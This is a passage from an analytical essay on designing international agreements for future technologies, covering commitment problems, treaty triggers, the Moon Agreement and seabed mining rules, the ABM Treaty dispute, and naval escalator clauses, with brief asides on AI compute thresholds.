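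Rigid terms are also risky. Suppose the negotiators counted on a penalty of 20 for leaving, but it turns out to be 10. If A is in the lead and must either accept 50 or leave, it will leave. B then gets 10, and the 20 that the treaty had saved is lost. If the treaty had allowed a move to 60/40, A would have done as well by staying as by leaving, and B would have had 40 instead of 10.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of flexibility. A rule written before anyone leads can cap what the leader may demand, at 60 in this case. If the parties simply agree to talk again, the leader can ask for as much as its strength allows. No rule foresees everything, and some international regimes do provide for periodic renegotiation, as Fearon notes. In that case it would help to specify that the old terms continue if the talks fail, so that the leader can't use the expiry date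 as a threat. (The leader could still withdraw, if the treaty lets it.)

### When no later penalty is large enough

Now suppose the technology turns out to be worth far more than anyone expected. The leader, A, could get 190 alone, and the two states could have 200 together. With a penalty of 20, A still needs at least 170, so B can count on 30 at most. If A no longer needs B's trade either, the penalty disappears and B can count on 10. At the extreme, A could eliminate B. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but who could each shoot the other in the back. The victim couldn't retaliate, so the prospect of meeting again deters neither of them. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence and claims that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before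 one state develops it. This inference from the theory depends on governments believing that the lead would be decisive.

If no penalty imposed after the shift will bind the leader, the parties have to arrange one beforehand. Each state could leave a deposit with a third party, which would hand it to the other side after a breach. In the original example, a deposit of 20 each would secure the equal split. With the larger prize, an equal split gives each state 100, so the leader would gain 90 by leaving, and each state would have to deposit 90 because nobody knows who will lead. They may not own that much before the technology exists. The custodian must also be beyond the reach of the new leader, which is hard to ensure if the technology has military uses. Even large sums may not deter a breach. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves after it invaded Ukraine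 in February 2022, and the war went on. This is weak evidence, though, because Russia had not set the money aside as a deposit and may not have expected to lose access to it.

Joint control of inputs keeps the leader's outside option from rising. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A later example is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, which put French and West German coal and steel, the materials of an arms industry, under a common authority. It is hard to say how much this contributed to peace, since American troops were also stationed in West Germany. Joint control can also fail, because a government could seize the mines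 and mills on its territory, or may find a substitute for the shared input. Knowledge is even harder to control, because a state can't give it back.

The parties can also carry out the duties that are hard to reverse while they are still equally powerful, for instance by destroying equipment or building a shared facility. They then make a definite sacrifice to guard against a danger that may never arrive, and they may restrict the wrong technology. It helps if power can change in small steps. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which territory is a source of strength and two states never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. Powell shows that they can fight if the odds jump, for example when a mountain pass changes hands. A technology that suddenly starts to work would cause a similar jump.

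A state that expects to lose power may act alone and use force before the shift. It then fights a war based on forecasts that may be wrong, and even success may only delay its rival or lead the rival to continue its work in secret. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. International inspectors had been able to visit the reactor, but they did not know about the uranium enrichment programme that Iraq began after the attack.

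## Choosing the event that starts an obligation

Deposits, shared facilities and the early destruction of equipment help only if the parties act before one of them is far ahead. If they don't want to act on the day they sign, they need a trigger that comes early enough. It should also be accurate, occurring when the danger or opportunity is real and not otherwise. The parties should be able to prove to each other that it has occurred, and none of them should be able to cause or prevent it for its own benefit. No kind of trigger does well on all four criteria.

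### Five kinds of trigger

The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) contains examples of all five kinds. It revised the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea's seabed mining rules, which most industrial countries had refused to accept. The rules apply to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the International Seabed Authority administers them.

One trigger was a date, 16 November 1998, after which states that had not ratified the agreement could no longer be provisional members of the Authority. The United States had signed without ratifying, so it lost its membership that day. Nobody could dispute the date, but it applied regardless of which states it excluded, and one of them was the country for which the negotiators had reserved a council seat as the world's largest economy.

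The negotiators made entry into force depend on a public event, the consent of forty states, including at least seven with early investments in seabed mining. Anyone can count ratifications, but a state whose ratification is essential can delay entry into force for everyone else. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

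The agreement also uses a measured threshold. Certain early explorers counted as financially and technically qualified once they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, with at least 10 per cent of it on the area they wanted. But spending is only a proxy for competence, and the state that certified the figure was the applicant's own sponsor. (A warship's tonnage and an AI system's benchmark score are measured thresholds too.)

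When a company applies to explore or mine, a commission of experts makes a recommendation to the Authority's Council, which has 36 member states. If the experts recommend approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days. The experts' recommendation can therefore take effect even if governments are deadlocked.

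The last kind of trigger is a declaration by one party. A state can start a two-year deadline for adopting seabed mining rules by telling the International Seabed Authority that one of its companies intends to apply. The letter is enough to prove that the trigger has occurred, but it shows only what the state wants.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each kind performs on its own.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Ease of proof | Openness to manipulation | Warning time |
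|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Low, because events may not keep to the calendar | Very easy | Low | Known from the start |
| Public event | High if the event itself is what matters | Easy | High if one state can block it | Often short |
| Measured threshold | As good as the proxy | Needs access to data | High if parties can stay just below it | Adjustable, by moving the threshold |
| Expert finding | Potentially the highest | Hard, because others can dispute the reasoning | Depends on who appoints the experts | Short if they wait for firm evidence |
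| Declaration | Low | Very easy | Very high | Whatever the treaty allows |

Drafters can combine triggers. A duty might begin when experts make a finding or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, so that a party can't postpone it forever by disputing the evidence.

### False alarms and missed crossings

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has crossed a line, and a test detects 90 per cent of crossings but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other cases. In 1,000 such cases, the test would catch 90 of the 100 crossings and give 45 false alarms in the remaining 900 cases. Only two in three of its 135 alarms would be right, even though the test sounds reliable.

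The parties could run a second test of the same quality and act only if both are positive, or act if either one is.

| Rule for acting | Crossings caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Both of two tests are positive | 81 | 2.25 | 97% |
| Either of two tests is positive | 99 | 87.75 | 53% |

Requiring two positives makes an alarm much more trustworthy, but it misses 19 per cent of crossings. Which rule is best depends on the cost of each mistake. Compared with a single test, requiring two positives adds 9 missed crossings and removes 42.75 false alarms. It is the better rule if a missed crossing does less than 4.75 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does more, the parties should act on either positive. (If the second test costs nothing, a single test is never the best choice in this example.)

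These figures hold only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and two laboratories that analyse the same contaminated sample do not. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 22 double false alarms remain, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 97 to 78 per cent.

If only 1 per cent of cases are crossings, rather than 10 per cent, fewer than one in six alarms from a single test will be right. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely, and the parties to a treaty may run the same test for years. A monthly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 46 per cent chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year with no crossings.

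It therefore makes sense to attach different duties to different amounts of evidence. A treaty could require the state to admit inspectors after one positive result, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and to shut something down after a second.

### How early the trigger must come

Even a perfect test is useless if it gives its result too late. If the dangerous quantity doubles at regular intervals, drafters can work out where to put the trigger:

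trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

If the quantity doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12 months, the quantity will double three times before the response is complete. The trigger must therefore be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. The table gives the trigger for other cases as a percentage of the dangerous level.

| Response time | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 8 months | Doubles every 12 months |
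|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 35% | 50% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 12.5% | 25% |

The response time includes waiting for the next measurement, arguing over the result and passing any necessary laws. If the parties measure only every six months, a 12-month response can take 18 months, and they have to lower the trigger to about 4 per cent.

The formula is sensitive to the forecast doubling time. Suppose the drafters expect 4 months and it turns out to be 3. The quantity then reaches the dangerous level nine months after the trigger, and is twice that level by the time the response is complete. The formula can't be used for a technology that suddenly starts to work, because there is no steady growth to measure.

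An early trigger also causes more false alarms, since growth may stop on its own. If there is a 20 per cent chance before each doubling that growth stops for good, only about half of the programmes that reach one eighth of the dangerous level will reach the full level. The parties would have imposed the duty on the other half unnecessarily. They can reduce false alarms by responding faster, which allows a later trigger. If they write the rules and train the inspectors in advance, cutting the response time from 12 months to 4, they can raise the trigger from one eighth to one half of the dangerous level.

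### "About to become feasible"

The Moon Agreement, by contrast, left almost the whole response to be decided after the trigger in Article 11(5), when mining is "about to become feasible". The parties agreed on the main purposes of the future mining regime but not on how to share the benefits. Those purposes include safe development and equitable sharing, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped to explore the Moon.

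"Feasible" could mean that a machine can extract water from lunar soil, that a company can do it at a profit, or that a government will pay for it at a loss. These conditions could be met decades apart. A state with rockets has reason to prefer the meaning that starts the obligation latest, while a state without them has reason to prefer the one that starts it earliest. There is no certifier to decide which meaning applies.

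The *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, available in full from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has two other provisions that partly fill the gap. The first requires parties to report any natural resources they discover, to the greatest extent "feasible and practicable". The second, Article 18, put the question of a review on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after entry into force. The Assembly took it up in 1994 and left the text unchanged. One third of the parties can also request a review conference if a majority agrees. The conference would have to consider the mining regime in the light of new technology, but the parties have never held one.

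The United Nations' depositary list for the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) shows 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Pakistan. France and India signed but did not ratify, and the United States, Russia and China did not sign. At Senate hearings in 1980, opponents led by the L5 Society, an American group that promoted space settlement, attacked the agreement as hostile to free enterprise and private property. The unfinished regime made their case easier, because a company could not know what it would owe, or whether it could mine at all before the regime existed.

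Governments then began to settle the question outside the agreement. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon, which 78 countries had signed by the end of October 2026. Under the Accords, extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, according to the passage quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*.

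In January 2023, less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, Saudi Arabia gave notice that it would leave the Moon Agreement. Its withdrawal took effect a year later. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* points out that no state had previously left any of the five United Nations space treaties. The timing suggests a connection to the Accords, but Astralytical notes that Saudi Arabia gave no reason for leaving.

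Nobody has mined the Moon, so the trigger has arguably not occurred and the clause has arguably not failed. But the countries most likely to mine are not parties, so the clause would not bind them whatever its trigger. Negotiating a regime would also be slow. Negotiators spent nine years on the Convention on the Law of the Sea, from 1973 to 1982, and another four from 1990 on making its mining rules acceptable to industrial countries. If a lunar regime took as long, the parties could have it ready in time only by recognising that mining was "about to become feasible" more than a decade before it was feasible.

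### The two-year rule for the seabed

The 1994 seabed agreement is more specific. The Council may begin writing mining rules whenever it thinks they are needed, or when it determines that commercial mining is "imminent". The second trigger resembles the one for the Moon, except that the agreement names who decides whether it has been met. Neither of the Council's triggers has a deadline, but if a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks for rules, the Council must adopt them within two years.

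If the two years run out before the rules are finished and an application is pending, the Council must still "consider and provisionally approve" it on the basis of the Convention, the 1994 agreement and any provisional rules. This was meant to prevent governments from blocking mining by never finishing the rules.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 inhabitants, made such a request in June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without rules. Nothing happened that day because the fallback requires a pending application, and the company had not applied. The Council set a new target of 2025 and also missed it. Its members disagreed about whether "consider and provisionally approve" would allow them to refuse an application.

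The fallback determines who gains from delay. If an application is pending, a company can benefit when the talks fail, so states that want strict environmental rules have reason to compromise. If no application is pending, delay benefits the states that don't want mining at all. By the summer of 2026 more than 45 states supported a moratorium, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*, and the annual assembly of the Authority's 172 members again ended without rules. The company may have held off because the threat to apply was more useful to it than an application that the Council might reject.

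Nauru's declaration was also a poor sign that mining was near. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reports that The Metals Company was still working on its commercial collection system in November 2026, more than five years later. The declaration did force the Council to work on the rules, but two years was too little time to settle rules on which so many governments disagreed.

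By then the company had turned to the United States, which is not a party to the Convention and claims the right, under a 1980 law, to license its citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. The Metals Company made this move in early 2025, while the Authority's talks were stalled, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). That April President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency responsible, to speed up its reviews. Since January 2026 companies have been able to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

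In May 2026 NOAA certified one of the company's applications to explore. Certification only leads to an environmental review, which must come before any permit. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, complaining that NOAA had kept the relevant studies from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that a decision on certifying the company's combined application, which includes commercial mining, was due by mid-December. At a conference in Japan, a senior NOAA official promised the first mining permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

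At the beginning of December 2026, then, the Authority had no mining rules and the company had no American mining permit. No commercial deep-sea mining had begun anywhere, as Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reported in November. (Those leases are for American waters near Samoa, where the two-year rule does not apply.)

The company has also not given up on mining through the Authority. In July 2026 the Council extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*, and Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace* identifies the holder as Nauru Ocean Resources. Before the July assembly, Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* reported that the Authority's members were considering asking an international tribunal about mining by states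 outside the Convention. They seem not to have asked, since the environmental group WWF told Swissinfo that the assembly's only major decision besides the budget was to let mining companies attend as provisional observers.

### Stopping short, hiding and rushing

A trigger changes the behaviour it is meant to detect. Suppose a state gains 0.5 from each unit of its programme but loses 6 from a duty that begins at 100 units. A state that wanted 110 units would stop at 99, because the last eleven would gain it only 5.5. Only a state that wants more than 111 will cross the line. Several states may then stay just below it, all close to the capability, without ever setting off the trigger. A state could also run two programmes of 60 units and claim that neither counts. Drafters can reduce this temptation by making the duty grow gradually with programme size and by counting all of a state's programmes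 together.

Vaguely defined triggers encourage the same behaviour. Under Article 6 of the Moon Agreement, parties doing scientific research may use lunar minerals "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions". A state could extract water for a permanent research base for years and claim that it had never begun the exploitation that Article 11 requires a regime to govern.

If passing a threshold triggers a burdensome duty, a state also has reason to hide that it has passed it. A party to the Moon Agreement that reported a rich deposit of ice would strengthen the case for talks on sharing it. If a duty costs 20 and there is a 25 per cent chance that others will discover a concealed result, the penalty for concealment has to exceed 80 to deter it. A state can also avoid testing so that it has nothing to report. A duty to run scheduled tests with outsiders present is therefore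 safer than a duty to disclose whatever a state finds.

When meeting a trigger brings a benefit, states have an incentive to exaggerate. A state that wanted an exploration contract for its company had reason to be lenient when it certified the $30 million.

Parties may also hurry to act before a rule applies to them. France carried out six nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then signed the test-ban treaty in September 1996. The American seabed mining applications look similar, but they are weaker evidence of a rush to beat the rules, because Washington was also inviting applications and the companies might have applied even if no international rules had been on the way. The Metals Company's first application for a mining permit, in April 2025, covered about 25,000 square kilometres, and its later combined application covers about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's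 *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Other companies have followed, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

Negotiators can remove the incentive to rush by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no state could qualify by quickly testing a device. But a past date does not restrain states that stay outside the treaty. India, which never joined, tested a device in 1974.

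## Writing rules for weapons and technologies that do not exist yet

A cut-off date could settle which states counted as nuclear powers because everyone knew what a nuclear explosion was. Drafting is harder when nobody has yet built the thing to be limited. Drafters can forbid a purpose, whatever the means, limit something measurable, such as a ship's tonnage or a radar's power, or describe a future device in general terms and promise to discuss it if somebody builds one.

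### Forbidding a purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It names no disease, and it covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". When biologists learned to splice genes the following year, the ban applied to engineered microbes as fully as to natural anthrax.

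The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same kind of rule, called the general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, points out that the rule combines a test of intent with an objective one. A government can lie about its intentions, but it will struggle to explain why it holds more of a pesticide ingredient than its farms could use.

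The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives the example of chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant. Chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it to kill people, although it is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists of chemicals. Inspectors use these lists, called schedules, to decide what to check. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, says the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

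A ban that relied on the lists alone would have missed Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. When attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, it was not on any schedule, but it was a chemical weapon under the general criterion. In November 2019, governments agreed to list the family, and the change took effect in June 2020. The convention's *Annex on Chemicals* allows them to list a substance before anyone uses it, for instance because its structure and likely properties resemble those of a listed agent, but someone must first know that the substance exists.

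Purpose is hard to verify because inspectors can count containers and analyse samples but can't measure intent. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or grow anthrax, and researchers need small amounts of a dangerous agent to develop defences against it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Clearer wording would not have helped, since nobody claimed that such a programme was legal.

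The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves the problem of weapons that do not exist yet by banning chemicals according to their intended purpose and using lists of chemicals to decide which factories face routine inspection. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal from the start, but inspectors may have no routine reason to look for it until governments list it.

### Limiting something measurable

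A measured limit is easier to check, but it invites designs that fall just outside it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons so that it would not use up any of Japan's quota. The London treaty of 1930 closed the gap by counting carriers of any size. (Proposals to cap the computing power used to train AI systems belong to this type.)

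In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set a limit on phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. A radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. A radar with 300 square metres of antenna could emit an average of up to 10,000 watts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) shows that the limit had exceptions, including radars for tracking objects in space.

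The Soviet Union later built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States said it was for early warning of missile attack, and the treaty allowed such radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward. No one disputed the radar's size, but because the treaty made an exception for space tracking, the two sides argued about its purpose. The Soviet foreign minister conceded the violation in 1989.

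### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The radar limit was part of the settlement around the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two countries signed in May 1972 to prevent nationwide defences against long-range missiles. According to the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each country could have two defended areas, reduced to one by a protocol of 1974, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each. Three passages matter for technologies that did not yet exist:

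- Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- In Article V, each party undertakes "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based".
- Agreed Statement D concerns ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that are "created in the future". Specific limitations on them "would be subject to discussion" in the treaty's consultative commission and to agreement under the article on amendments.

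In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on lasers and other missile defences, many of which would be in space. Until then, American officials had said that the treaty banned tests of such weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development involving "new physical concepts" and ruled out only deployment.

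Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, shows that the new, broad reading of the treaty agreed with the older, narrow one on most points but differed on tests of new kinds of weapons in space or on other mobile platforms.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an anti-missile laser at a fixed site on an agreed range | Allowed | Allowed |
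| Testing an anti-missile laser in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Testing an ordinary interceptor missile in space | Banned | Banned |
| Deploying an anti-missile laser | Banned unless the parties agree | Banned unless the parties agree |

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading. He took "currently consisting of" to limit the definition to the kinds of components that existed in 1972. On this reading, Article V did not apply to lasers, and only Statement D did. Nitze writes in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that Statement D provided for new systems being "created", and that both governments accepted that creating something could include developing and testing it. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's archive, adds that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future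 technology.

Defenders of the narrow reading replied that Article II defined a system by what it did and that the word "currently" showed the list of components was open. The narrow reading fits the text better, mainly because Statement D uses the term "ABM systems" for future devices, which makes little sense if the term covers only the hardware of 1972. Statement D also had a purpose under this reading. Article V does not mention fixed lasers on land, so the statement made clear that a country could develop one but not deploy it without agreement. Harbour accepts that the treaty then bans some deployments twice, but Raymond Garthoff, one of the American negotiators, answered that nothing forbids redundancy in a treaty.

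The negotiating record is less clear. In August 1971 the White House told the American delegation to seek a ban on testing new kinds of mobile systems but to keep tests of fixed ones legal, without drawing attention to that loophole. The delegation's draft of Article V explicitly covered "other devices". The delegation dropped those words in September, after the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that the Soviet text covered "any type of present or future components". Harbour considers Karpov's agreement the best evidence that Moscow had accepted the ban.

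Paul Nitze, who had also been a negotiator and was now Reagan's arms control adviser, disagreed. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he argues that Karpov could have meant future versions of ordinary missiles and radars. He also recalls that Garthoff discussed "other physical principles" at length with the Soviet side without giving a single example, and only later got permission to mention lasers. Each government wanted to learn about the other's research without revealing its own, so neither could insist on a clear definition.

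### How Congress settled the dispute

Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, said that the new, broader reading made the treaty "a dead letter", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Threaten to Curb 'Star Wars'* (1985). Most of the other American negotiators also supported the narrow reading. After protests from Congress and the NATO allies, Reagan compromised. His directive of 11 October, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), called a broader reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one. Nitze had advised much the same, because the planned five-year, $26 billion programme did not need the broader reading.

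In March 1987, Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the ratification hearings and found no statement that explicitly supported the broad reading and several that supported the narrow one, the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported. Senator Pete Wilson countered that the negotiators had failed to get the Soviet Union to agree to the ban but had told the Senate that they had succeeded. If so, Nunn said, the Senate had ratified a different contract from the one between the two superpowers. In his next study, which ran to 300 pages according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer again favoured the broad reading but conceded that the language was ambiguous.

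The treaty gave no outsider the power to decide, so Congress used its control of the budget. In September 1987 the Senate voted 58–38 to forbid SDI tests that broke the traditional reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System*. In the compromise that followed, the administration agreed not to run such tests for a year, and the law did not mention that reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved* reported that SDI got $3.9 billion of the $5.7 billion Reagan had requested.

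Congress tried to go further in 1988 with a bill that would have kept the test limits and allowed only $85 million for a space-based interceptor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$299 Billion in Defense Funds OKd*. Reagan vetoed it, and the Heritage Foundation's *Why Bush Should Prepare His Veto of the Senate SDI Proposal* claims that he got the funding he wanted in the new version. That May, the Senate also attached a condition to another arms treaty, forbidding later presidents to reinterpret that treaty in ways that contradicted the testimony of the administration's own witnesses. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Clinton administration formally returned in July 1993 to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, under which the ban on mobile systems applies "without regard to the technology utilized".

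To stay within the narrow reading, SDI's engineers limited the power and sensitivity of their test equipment, avoided connecting the parts into a working system, and did not aim at anything on a ballistic path. Reagan acknowledged in his directive that these limits made the programme slower, more expensive and less technically certain. In May 1988 a Defense Department panel said the dispute over interpretation was damaging the programme more than anything else. But the technology was also far from ready. In 1987 the American Physical Society estimated that scientists would need at least a decade to judge how well lasers and particle beams would work as missile defences.

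Even the broad reading might not have helped the most important weapon in the early plans, a space-based interceptor that destroys a missile by hitting it. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Weinberger* warned in late 1987 that both readings would ban testing it in space if it did not count as "based on other physical principles". In January 1988, Sofaer listed the administration's conflicting views in *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State*. The SDI office applied the phrase to every interceptor of this kind. Its director, General James Abrahamson, had applied it to the space-based version but not a ground-based one, and Nitze thought the space-based weapon was simply a missile.

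### What a promise to negotiate is worth

Statement D left the limits on new systems to later talks, but under both readings neither side could deploy them until those talks succeeded. A government that wanted to deploy a laser therefore needed the other's consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the opposite default. In Article VI, every party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. If the talks fail or never start, the nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons.

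The International Court of Justice considered Article VI in a 1996 advisory opinion for the United Nations General Assembly. A duty to negotiate, like the CFE parties' promise of further talks, usually does not require agreement, but the judges held unanimously that states must both pursue negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament and "bring to a conclusion" those talks. The opinion isn't binding and set no deadline. The Marshall Islands later sued India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom for failing to negotiate. The court dismissed all three cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so it never decided whether any of those states had broken the duty.

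In *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018), the court had to decide whether a duty to negotiate existed at all. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879. It argued that decades of diplomatic notes and declarations obliged Chile to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the sea. In a 1950 note, Chile had said it was open to formal negotiations. The judges rejected the claim by 12 votes to 3. They held that states can bind themselves to negotiate, but that the words and circumstances must show they intended to be bound, and repeated willingness to talk does not show this.

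By that test, "undertakes" in Article VI creates a clearer duty than "would be subject to discussion" in Statement D. But Statement D probably restrained governments more, because it came with a ban that lasted until the parties agreed.

Negotiators can also attach a penalty to failed talks. In Article XI of the ABM Treaty, the parties agreed to keep negotiating limits on offensive weapons. The American delegation declared that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could jeopardise US supreme interests and give the United States grounds to withdraw. Five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it left for other reasons. The declaration was only a unilateral statement, and leaving would have freed the Soviet Union to build defences too.

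### Too vague or too exact

The phrase "other physical principles" failed because it was too vague. It gave no examples or measurements, and in 1988 American officials could not agree whether it covered their own interceptor. By early 1987, Nitze and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had discussed a fix that would have listed the new technologies and set a threshold for each, like the three million for radars, below which tests would be unrestricted. The two governments never adopted it.

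Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is vague about time. Everyone can recognise a world without nuclear weapons, but "at an early date" sets no point at which a government is late.

The 10,000-ton definition of an aircraft carrier failed because it was too exact, and the chemical schedules would have failed the same way without the general-purpose criterion. Exact numbers can also cover too much. The ABM Treaty had no precise line between the defences it limited and defences against shorter-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators exempted interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. American critics objected that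 these numbers would restrict defences the treaty was never meant to cover, and the agreement never entered into force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most promising design of these cases because it defines its ban broadly, by purpose, and gives inspectors exact lists. A treaty on an unknown technology could add the useful part of Statement D, a ban on deploying any new version until the parties have agreed on its limits. A country that invents a new version would then have a reason to negotiate, but the other side could also block a harmless use by refusing to agree.

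## Limits that adjust: escalator clauses and scheduled revision

Drafters can avoid giving every party a veto over new limits by settling in advance how a limit will change. The four main ways to do this differ in who can trigger a change and who can block it.

| What happens when the condition is met | Who holds the initiative | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The limit changes automatically | Nobody, unless a state can cause or prevent the condition | Battleship guns in the 1936 naval treaty |
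| A party may exceed the limit after giving notice | That party | Destroyers and submarines in the 1930 naval treaty |
| A committee or a meeting revises the limit for everyone | A majority, usually guided by experts | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| The parties must meet | Whoever can call the meeting, but any party can block a change | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 |

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

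The Washington treaty set a ratio for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could each replace their old ships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

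Under Article XXI, a party could call a conference if it thought that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The United States also had to arrange one after eight years, in 1931, "in view of possible technical and scientific developments". Amendments at either conference needed every party's agreement, so a dissatisfied state could call a conference but could not change the limits alone. The London conference of 1930 replaced the technical review and left the limits on battleship size and guns unchanged.

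In London, the United States, Britain and Japan also limited their smaller warships, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Britain therefore risked being bound by its limits while its neighbours kept building. Article 21, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, dealt with this through an escalator clause, which lets a party exceed a limit by a set procedure when a named outside event occurs. If one of the three thought that new construction by an outside power materially affected its security, it could tell the others how much it needed to add and why, and then go ahead. The other two could not refuse, and consultation came only afterwards, but they could make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

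### Old destroyers and submarines in 1936

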